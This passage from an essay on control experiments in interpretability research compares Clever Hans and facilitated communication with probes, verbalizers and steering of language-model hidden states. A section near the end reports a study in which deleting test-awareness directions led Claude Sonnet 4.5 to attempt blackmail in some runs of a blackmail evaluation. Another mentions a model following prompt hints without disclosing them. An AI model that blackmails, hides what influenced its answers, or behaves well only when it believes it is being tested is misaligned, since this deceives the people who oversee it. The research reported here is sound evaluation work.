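| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans. Hans answered correctly in 2 of 35 trials (6%) when he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 trials when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures. The 89% and 6% come from this test of vision, although Horse Journals, like other sources, mistakenly links them to whether von Osten knew the answer.

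The questioners were doing the arithmetic, and Hans was watching their heads. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and Hans, who was very good at noticing small movements, stopped. Most questioners had no idea they were moving. Pfungst could make Hans give any answer by moving deliberately, and could make him fail by keeping still.

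The experiments also showed how easily information can leak into a blind test. With smaller blinders, Hans answered 24% of questions correctly when he could not see the questioner, and 72% when Pfungst was unsure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Counting the doubtful trials as blind would have given a score of 53%, suggesting that Hans did not need to see anyone. In another test, Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right although the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper was present and knew those four.

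Von Osten rejected Pfungst's explanation. According to the podcast Skeptoid, he replied that Hans could tell when questioners were ignorant, lost respect for them and stopped cooperating. That might explain why Hans failed when questioners did not know the answer, but it cannot explain why he failed when he wore blinders, because those questioners did know it.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator helps a person with little or no speech point to letters or type. *Perspective*, a 2022 article by supporters of the method, explains that the facilitator may hold the person's hand or elbow, touch their shoulder, or only sit nearby. The original aim was to withdraw this support as the person improved. Some people who had never spoken began to produce fluent sentences, which raised the question of who was writing them.

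In 1993, Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested 12 clients at one institution with 9 facilitators. The client and the facilitator each saw a picture that the other could not see, and the client was asked to type what was in their own picture, with the facilitator's support. The two pictures were the same in some trials and different in others. If the client saw a cup and the facilitator saw a hat, "cup" would suggest that the client was the author and "hat" that the facilitator was.

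When the pictures differed, the clients never typed the name of their own picture. Every label that matched a picture matched the one only the facilitator had seen. The clients also could not do the task without support. The researchers concluded that the facilitators were determining the words without realising it.

Other controlled studies had similar results. *Controlled Studies*, a list compiled by critics of the method, includes one that found no evidence of valid communication in any of 11 participants. With so small a sample, the true rate of valid communication could still be as high as about 28%. The list also describes experiments by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) on whether facilitators can write messages without knowing it. Students acting as facilitators answered correctly for a partner who had not heard the questions, but still gave the partner some of the credit.

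The American Psychological Association resolved in 1994 that facilitated communication had no scientifically demonstrated support. In 2018, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association called it a discredited technique that people should not use. The association also advised against the Rapid Prompting Method, in which an assistant holds up a letterboard instead of supporting the person's arm.

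Supporters reply that formal tests make clients anxious and that naming a picture on demand may be harder for them than conversation. This could explain why a client who was shown a cup makes an error or types nothing, but not why the client types "hat" when only the facilitator has seen a picture of a hat.

In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), Jaswal and colleagues recorded the eye movements of nine autistic people as they spelled out answers on a letterboard held by an assistant. The participants pointed to about one letter per second and usually looked at each letter about half a second before pointing to it. The researchers argued that people waiting for cues could not have spelled so quickly and accurately, and that the participants were choosing the letters themselves.

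The linguist Katharine Beals and other critics objected that the assistants held the board and knew the questions. A person responding to an assistant's cues must also look at a letter before pointing to it, and with practice might learn to anticipate common sequences of letters. The eye movements are evidence against the simple account that someone else moves a passive hand, but they do not show who supplied the content. Asking about something the assistant had not seen could test that directly.

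Newer studies leave the same question open. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) found signs of both the client's and the facilitator's writing style in facilitated texts, but could not determine who originated the ideas. In *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) used motion sensors to study authorship in a single case. They acknowledge that most controlled studies had failed to confirm that the autistic participants were the authors.

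### Probes and random labels

A probe can also supply the knowledge it appears to find, because it is trained on the task. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model's hidden states distinguish nouns from verbs. If the states only identify each word, the probe can still learn from its labelled examples that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It will then do well on new sentences containing those words, even though the grammatical knowledge is in the probe rather than the hidden states.

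Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to check for this. They assigned each word one of 45 grammatical labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence, for example. These labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Because each word keeps its label, memorising the labels also helps on new sentences, as it could in the real task.

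They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. These were the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

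The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large neural network could memorise almost any set of labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The control also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

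Low selectivity does not prove that the hidden states lack the information, because a probe that can memorise may not rely on memory in the real task. The random task also differs from real grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random task always gives it the same label. The result also depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the states came from an untrained network, probably because those states made the words harder to identify.

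Researchers can adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate hidden states that led to success on a task from those that did not. Success was more common at some positions in the text, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, by an average AUC difference of about 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so position alone could not explain their success.

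### The dead salmon and untrained networks

Another control is to run the whole analysis on something that cannot have the ability being tested. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling.

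When they compared the scans taken during the photographs with those taken during rest, 16 of 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, showed a significant difference. The threshold for each voxel was p < 0.001, so chance alone would be expected to produce

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

significant voxels. Neighbouring voxels also tend to resemble each other, so false positives often appear in clusters. After Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no significant voxels remained.

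*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned, and tested whether its hidden states distinguished positive from negative film reviews. They found "significant" correlations when they did not correct for multiple comparisons. A probe also sorted the reviews better than chance.

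The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons, as the salmon's did, but the probe's success has another cause. Even with random weights, BERT produces different numbers for different words. Those numbers preserve information about which words a review contains, so the probe itself can learn that reviews containing "awful" are usually negative.

A fairer test compares a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 random versions of BERT and calculated

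p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

For example, if 12 of the 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained network, p would be 13/101, or about 0.13. On film reviews, every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did reliably better than the random networks.

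This shows that much of a probe's score can come from information that was already in the words, rather than from what the layers learned. The other layers may still contain information about grammar or sentiment. The trained network's advantage on the reviews did grow in its later layers, and the test may have been too weak to confirm it.

Researchers can also randomise only part of a network to find where information comes from. In a small model called Pythia, the lists of numbers that represent place names at the input already predicted about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. Randomising only the layers above these lists reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers predicted location slightly better than the input did and, by the last layer, clearly better than the random layers. The model had therefore learned some geography, but a comparison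 with guessing would have attributed to its layers information that was already in the input.

### Verbalizers with different knowledge

Verbalizers resemble facilitators more closely than probes do, because a verbalizer is a language model with extensive knowledge of its own. It can invent details, and it can also give a correct answer that did not come from the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state from a target model into a second model's prompt and lets the second model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about the hidden states of all the tokens.

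They began with questions that researchers had used to evaluate these methods, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the original text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, without any hidden states. The average scores over six kinds of question were:

| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of all tokens (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
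| One hidden state (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method scored higher than the text alone, so a high score on these questions does not show that a verbalizer has found knowledge inside the target. LIT might recover the words "United States" from the hidden states and then supply "dollar" itself. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states. When an ordinary copy of Llama answered the questions using only the reconstructed text, it again averaged 64%.

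The researchers then gave the target and the verbalizer different knowledge, which is the language-model equivalent of showing them different pictures. They trained the target on biographies of invented people that gave each person's country, favourite food and favourite sport. In one version, these details fitted the stereotypes the names suggested. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, although the verbalizer had never seen the biographies. In another version, they shuffled the details among the people so that the names were no longer a clue, and LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts the target had learned.

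In a third version, the countries, foods and other details were invented too. Both methods scored zero on every kind of question, even though the target had learned the facts. This result is hard to interpret on its own, because the verbalizer would have had to write names it had never encountered. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its countries and foods were real.

In a larger set of invented biographies, with no more than ten possible answers for each kind of detail, Li and colleagues also varied which model knew the facts. Averaged over the six kinds of detail, their results were:

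| Who had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 24% | 35% |
| Verbalizer only | 27% | 37% |

If the verbalizers had reported only what the target knew, they should have scored zero in the second row. A random guess would be right at least 10% of the time, which makes this comparison less clear. Patchscopes also had an advantage, since the researchers counted it as correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer. But guessing should help about equally in both rows, and the scores were no higher when the target knew the facts. This is strong evidence that the answers did not depend on what the target knew.

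The facts may also have been hard to read from the target's hidden states by any method, since a linear probe averaged only about 25%. The experiments used fairly small models and did not include natural language autoencoders. Those are rewarded in training for descriptions that help rebuild a hidden state, so their training favors using that state more strongly. But a good guess from the verbalizer's own knowledge can also help rebuild it. Researchers could test whether the descriptions draw on the hidden state by teaching the target a new fact after training the verbalizer, then checking whether the descriptions mention it.

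### Another model's hidden states

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may detect only that a question is hard. Any competent model could detect that, so the probe's success would not show privileged knowledge, which is information in a model's own states that an outside observer of the same text could not supply. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach and colleagues tested for such knowledge by training probes on the hidden states of other models.

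The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe read the hidden state at the end of a question, before any answer, and predicted whether a particular model would answer correctly. To predict Llama's success, for example, one probe used Llama's own states and others used Gemma's or Qwen's states for the same question. Another used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but does not answer questions. Three of the datasets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics.

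On the full datasets, a model's own states had little or no advantage in predicting its success. For facts, Gemma's own states beat the best alternative by about 0.02 in AUC, but Llama's and Qwen's did not. Gemma's states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may just represent questions more informatively. In mathematics, no model's own states had an advantage.

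Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison could hide privileged knowledge. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If Gemma's states reveal whether Gemma knows an answer, they will therefore usually predict Llama's success as well. The researchers kept the same probes but tested them again on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the AUC for a model's own states minus the best AUC from another source:

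| Subject | All questions | Questions where the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.012 to +0.021 | +0.015 to +0.034 |
| Mathematics | −0.025 to 0.000 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

When the models disagreed about facts, each model's own states had a small but statistically reliable advantage on all three datasets. The researchers put it at about 5% of the distance between the best alternative's AUC and a perfect AUC of 1. The largest advantage, for Gemma on a set of trivia questions, was 0.034, or 6.8% of that distance. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the best alternative, which is chance, and about 0.53 for Gemma's own states, which is barely better.

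The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. When Gemma is right and Llama is wrong, any sign in Gemma's states that Gemma knows the answer pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction about Llama. The size of the gap is therefore not a clean measure of Llama's privileged knowledge. But a model's own states also did better than the embedding model, which has no answers of its own to skew the probe. This makes it more likely that the states contain some information specific to each model.

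The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because whether a model remembers a fact depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is more visible in the problem itself. The results by layer also fit this explanation. For facts, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, as we might expect if the model were retrieving something from memory. The larger Qwen 3 32B showed a similar advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

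Much of the probes' ability to predict success came from the subject of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. They kept 76% on one mathematics dataset, where words such as "eigenvalue" may indicate a hard problem. On the other mathematics dataset, made up of everyday word problems, their performance fell to chance.

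A model can know something without having privileged knowledge of it. If Llama and Gemma both know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, Llama's states and Gemma's states may be equally good at predicting that either model will answer correctly. The control helps check whether a model has special access to its own abilities, but it would miss anything that both models know.

### Text-only comparisons

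A simpler control is to predict the same result from the text alone. The J-lens is much less able than a verbalizer to add facts of its own, because it applies the same fixed calculation to every hidden state at a given layer. But a person or classifier must still interpret the words it lists, and may rely on clues that are also in the text.

A commenter on Neel Nanda's review of the J-lens posted a small test comparing the lens with word counts. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes followed hints in its prompts without mentioning them, and the commenter had labels for these cases. A detector based on the J-lens identified them with an AUC of 0.746, while one that used only word frequencies in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the J-lens was better than counting words.

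The commenter also applied the J-lens to the same questions without the hints, but kept the labels from the versions with hints. There was no hidden behaviour to find, so the AUC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. That interval excludes 0.5, although the commenter called the result chance. The questions probably contained clues to the labels, perhaps because the model was more likely to follow hints on certain subjects. Such clues could account for more than a third of the detector's above-chance performance on the original prompts, where its AUC was 0.746.

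A text-only comparison would also help with the study that included the Volvo question, because a classifier trained only on the wording of the questions and answers would show how much the standard form of the database answers gave away. People could judge the J-lens word lists without seeing the prompts that produced them, so they could not read their own expectations into the lists.

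## Whether the decoded information is used

A model may not use information that can be decoded from its hidden states. Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with young children, who can show that they know something in one way but fail to act on it in another.

Jean Piaget described a task in which a researcher repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and the infant reaches for it each time. The researcher then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, infants of about 8 to 12 months often reach for A again, and some look at B as they do so. Hofstadter and Reznick found in 1996 that infants' gaze was correct more often than their reach.

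Three-year-olds show a similar gap when they sort cards. In a 1996 study by Zelazo, Frye and Rapus, children sorted cards by one feature, such as colour, and then had to sort them by another, such as shape. Many kept sorting by the first feature, though they correctly answered questions such as "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?"

Language models can also state one thing and do another. In work by Schmied and colleagues, a model calculated in writing which of several gambles scored highest and then chose a different one (cited in Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*).

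### Weak memories and strong habits

The psychologist Yuko Munakata proposed that knowledge comes in degrees, and that a memory can be strong enough for one response but too weak for another. Suppose looking at the right place requires a memory of strength 0.2, and reaching against a habit requires 0.6. An infant whose memory has a strength of 0.4 will look at B and reach for A. It would be a false positive to conclude that this infant has the same knowledge as an older child and merely fails to act on it.

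Munakata demonstrated the idea in 1998 with a small neural network. One group of units represented the hiding places, and connections from these units back to themselves kept them active during the delay. Each trial at A also strengthened the connections that led to A, which left a lasting bias toward A. When the self-connections were weak, as Munakata supposed they are in young infants, the activity for B faded and this bias determined the output. Strong self-connections maintained enough activity for the network to output B.

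The network had separate outputs for gaze and reach that drew on the same units. The gaze output responded throughout the trial, but the reach output responded only when the hiding places came within reach. At intermediate strengths, the gaze output favoured B while the reach output still favoured A. The network therefore reproduced the infants' behaviour without a full memory of B that the reaching system could not access.

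Adele Diamond emphasised inhibition instead. In her account, an infant may remember that the toy is at B but be unable to hold back a reach that has worked before, because the prefrontal cortex is still immature. This seems to fit well with infants looking at B while reaching for A. Diamond also gave memory a role, since older infants make the error only after a longer delay.

Munakata and Yerys tested the two ideas in 2001 by changing the questions in the card task. "Where do the trucks go?" mentions only shape, whereas a card with a red truck also shows a colour that suggests the wrong pile. When they asked where the *red* trucks go in the shape game, children did about as badly on the questions as on the sorting. The original gap therefore came at least partly from an easier question. This result does not rule out the inhibition account, because the word "red" may also create a response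 the child must hold back.

### Readable but too weak to matter

A trained probe can detect even fainter traces than an infant's gaze can. Suppose that, along some direction in a model's hidden states, true and false statements differ by an amount Δ, and that unrelated variation has a standard deviation of σ. How well a probe can separate them depends on the ratio

d′ = Δ / σ,

while the effect on the model's output score is roughly

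g × Δ,

where g is how strongly the later layers respond to that direction. If Δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.005, d′ is 4, which gives a nearly perfect AUC of 0.998. But if g is 0.5, the difference shifts the output score by only 0.01, which will rarely change an answer.

We can distinguish three degrees of knowledge. Information is encoded if a trained probe can recover it from the hidden states. It is available for some uses if changing it alters the model's behaviour on a particular task, and available for general use if the same change affects behaviour on many different tasks. The infant's memory of B, for example, is available for looking but not yet for reaching. A probe alone can show only that information is encoded, so researchers have to intervene on the hidden states to show that it is available.

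### Deleting and swapping

To delete a concept, a researcher needs a direction v that represents it, scaled to a length of 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to the chosen layer and take the hidden state h.
2. Measure how much of the concept h contains, which is h · v.
3. Subtract that amount: h′ = h − (h · v) v.
4. Let the remaining layers continue from h′, and compare the output with the original.

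A swap exchanges two concepts. If h contains an amount s of "spider" and an amount t of "ant", the new state is

h′ = h + (t − s) v_spider + (s − t) v_ant.

With s = 5 and t = 1, the researcher removes four units of "spider" and adds four of "ant", leaving the rest of h unchanged. A simpler method, steering, just adds some amount of a direction to h. Researchers often repeat these changes at several layers and tokens, because the model might otherwise recover the original concept from a layer or token they had not changed.

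An intervention can change an answer just by damaging the model, so a changed answer does not by itself show that the model uses the decoded information. Researchers check for damage by confirming that the output still makes sense and by making changes of the same size in other directions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports steering along both a probe's direction and an unrelated one, since general damage should change answers about equally often in either case.

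These checks can still give misleading results. A large push may change the answer by a route that the model never uses on its own. A deletion that has no effect may have missed a second copy of the information or used a slightly wrong direction.

### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

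The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, here drawn from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True". The top 200 in each ranking had only 22 features in common, though chance would produce about two.

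They next deleted sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed:

| Features deleted | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting how active each feature was | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
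| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The size of the deletion does not explain the differences either, because removing the features most aligned with the probe took away more than twice as much of the hidden state as removing those high in both rankings.

The study's title overstates its results. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model used some of the information the probe decoded. The attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. The study also covers only one layer of one model.

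The changed answers may have little to do with truth. In a set of 800 statements, deleting the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". If half of the statements were true, the reported accuracies imply that the model's answers separated true from false statements about equally well before and after the deletion, with a d′ of about 1.4. The separation was in reverse because the model was trying to deceive. The deletion mainly changed the criterion, making the model less likely to answer "True". Checking that the answers were valid would not reveal this change. The result shows that these features influence the choice between two words, but it is weaker evidence that they carry the model's knowledge of the facts.

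*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions that strongly affect later layers made steering work much better and largely preserved the probes' ability to detect concepts. The ordinary probes had apparently relied partly on directions that predicted a concept but had little effect on the output.

### Moving Paris to Germany

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared decoding and steering for categories such as a city's country or an animal's group. They calculated a direction for each category and tested whether it identified the right category for items from parts of the hierarchy they had not used to build the method. They then gave the model a phrase such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. They counted the intervention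 as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B: decoded | Llama 3.2 3B: steered | Qwen3 14B: decoded | Qwen3 14B: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

Random directions of the same size almost never worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded 0.14% of the time, compared with 56% for the calculated directions. The steering therefore depended on the concept and not just on disturbing the model.

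Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the models had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so Qwen3 14B could use its knowledge of the organisms. The low figure of 12% for organisms therefore shows that this direction gave poor control over that knowledge, not that the model has knowledge it does not use. The model may have relied on other directions, or on a calculation that a single direction cannot capture.

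### Readability during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when in training a direction becomes readable and when it begins to affect answers. Xun used six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from different stages of training. At eight of these stages, Xun trained probes on four kinds of simple task and then steered the models along the probes' directions.

The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from training step 1,000 of 143,000 for every model size. The AUC of the largest model's own answer scores rose much more slowly, from 0.52 to 0.91 by the end of training. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it shifted the answers in the wrong direction.

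In most cases Xun never found that the direction became effective, although the paper's subtitle states that representations become readable "before they become causal". The only clear success was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 tests and a threshold of two standard deviations, chance would produce about one such success. A smaller replication on OLMo 2 gave similar but weaker results.

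The steering may also have been too weak. The standard push had a length of 1, while the largest model's hidden states typically extended about 2.2 along the same direction by the end of training. Xun found no effect at other strengths either, which makes this explanation less likely, but a much larger push might still have an effect.

Information that probes can read early in training may not have been learned. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes recovered one geometric property almost as well from networks with random weights (scores of 0.68 to 0.69) as from trained models (0.72 to 0.74). Xun's earliest stage was step 1,000, so those results show only that the information was encoded, not whether probes would have done just as well before any training.

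Ravulapalli and Chadha obtained a different result with Pythia. They gave the models lists that paired names with tasks, added some distracting text, and asked for the task that went with one name. When a model answered wrongly, they pushed its hidden state away from the answer it had given and toward another. They used a push half as long as the hidden state itself, which was probably much larger than Xun's. For the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers of corrected errors were:

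| Training step | Errors | Push toward the right answer | Push toward the probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, the later layers could already respond to the right direction. But Ravulapalli and Chadha supplied the answer in that condition, much as a facilitator might, so the 239 corrections do not show that the model knew the answer. The push toward the probe's answer is better evidence, and it became more effective at later steps. This could be because the probe chose the right answer more often, because the model responded more strongly, or both.

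Counting only corrected errors can also hide new ones. At step 8,000, the push toward the probe's answer corrected 56 errors, but accuracy over all 400 trials fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, so the push must have turned about 63 of the 102 correct answers into wrong ones. By the end of training, it did this to only about two correct answers and raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

Even a model's output scores can contain information that doesn't affect which answer it picks. In an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, and a model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2. The model always picks option 0, because option 1 scores only −2 or −1, but anyone who sees option 1's score can work out the right answer.

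Something similar may happen as Pythia learns. The right answer ranked second in 12 of 232 errors at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the end of training, and the typical gap between it and the top-ranked answer shrank by nearly half. The errors at the two stages were on different questions, so the comparison does not track individual memories. But it fits Munakata's idea that knowledge becomes stronger before it is strong enough to determine a response.

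### Swapping unspoken words

The J-lens lists the words a hidden state makes a model more likely to write, and gives researchers a direction for each word. Like a probe's output, the list alone does not show whether the model uses the information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the J-lens to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If the J-lens only recorded decisions made elsewhere, changing what it reads should not change the model's answer.

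In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was not in the prompt. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

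The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers used the concept to work out the answer.

Another experiment separated two uses of the same information. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representations throughout the question that followed. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

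"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so reading the J-lens could not have revealed which tasks depended on the word. The fluent Spanish shows that the swap had not damaged the model generally. To continue the passage, the model must have used information about the language that the swap left intact. The researchers changed only the question, so that information could have come from the Spanish text itself. The J-lens word was therefore available for naming the language and answering questions about it, but the model relied on something else to write in the language.

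### Deleting signs of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also used deletion to study whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a version of the blackmail test, and without intervention it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. They then deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

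The deleted directions evidently affected the model's behaviour, but the change does not show that the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test. In most runs after the deletion, it still refused to commit blackmail, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The 180 runs also came from six prompts, so they are less informative than 180 separate scenarios would be.

The deletion may also have removed more than test awareness. Fragments such as "fals" and "hypoth" could help a model doubt a claim or consider an action's consequences. If deleting 28 unrelated but equally active words left the blackmail rate at zero, that would tie the increase more closely to test awareness. The current result is evidence that the model can use the information for at least one purpose, deciding how to act, and the model often put that information into words as well.

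### One change, many answers

The best evidence that a model uses the same decoded information across tasks comes from making the same change in each task. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If it had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap should not have changed all three answers.

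The effect was less consistent across other concepts. The researchers tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question for each. The intended answer came first in 76 (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may do simple arithmetic without the directions that the J-lens reads, or it may represent small numbers in a form that does not match the number words. The failures with number words therefore do not show that its knowledge of numbers is less widely available.

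Sakata and colleagues found a similar spread through their hierarchies. In one case, they changed only the country for the city of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco. When they asked about larger regions, Northern Africa became more probable than Western Asia, and Africa more probable than Asia. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits meant to move a place to another continent changed the country 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. The continent often changed even when the country did not, so the model was probably not inferring the continent step by step from the new country. The edits changed several related answers but did not give the model a fully consistent new belief about where the place was.

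## Recognition that shows without being reported

Researchers can show that a language model uses information by changing its hidden states. With people, they more often look for effects of knowledge on the body or on choices. These effects sometimes appear in people who deny having the knowledge, because brain damage keeps them from reporting it or because they want to hide it.

### Faces that patients cannot recognise

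Prosopagnosia is an inability to recognise faces, which some people acquire through brain damage. They may still know a friend by voice or name.

Bauer (1984), in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, showed a patient with prosopagnosia familiar faces, each with five possible names. The patient chose the right name no more often than chance (20%). Bauer also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in response to something significant. This response identified the right name far more accurately than the patient's choices did.

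Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, found the same kind of response without using names. Two patients had frequent, large skin responses to the faces of people they had known but not to strangers' faces. Their *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988) reported similar results in four patients whose ratings did not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar faces.

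A missing skin response is much weaker evidence. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (1995), by Tranel and colleagues, describes four patients with damage to a different area, low in the front of the brain. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses to those faces were no different from their responses to unfamiliar ones. An examiner who relied on skin conductance would have missed recognition that these patients could report.

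The hidden recognition may occur because the patients' face recognition system is intact but disconnected from awareness, or because the system is damaged and produces a signal too weak for them to notice. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, favour the second explanation, partly because some patients can recognise faces under the right conditions.

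In one earlier case, a patient called PV looked at eight faces together and could not name any. When the researchers told her that all eight people had the same profession, she said they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details about the eighth. They were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. She also named eight actors this way, but no singers or television personalities. When she later saw the faces one at a time, she recognised none of them.

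Pitcher and colleagues tried a similar approach with a patient called Herschel. They showed him photos of famous people one at a time, then all the photos of each person together. In the first session, he did not recognise King Charles, Paul McCartney or the politician Priti Patel from any single photo, but he identified all three from the groups. He never claimed to recognise any of the strangers the researchers had included, so a greater willingness to guess is unlikely to explain the improvement.

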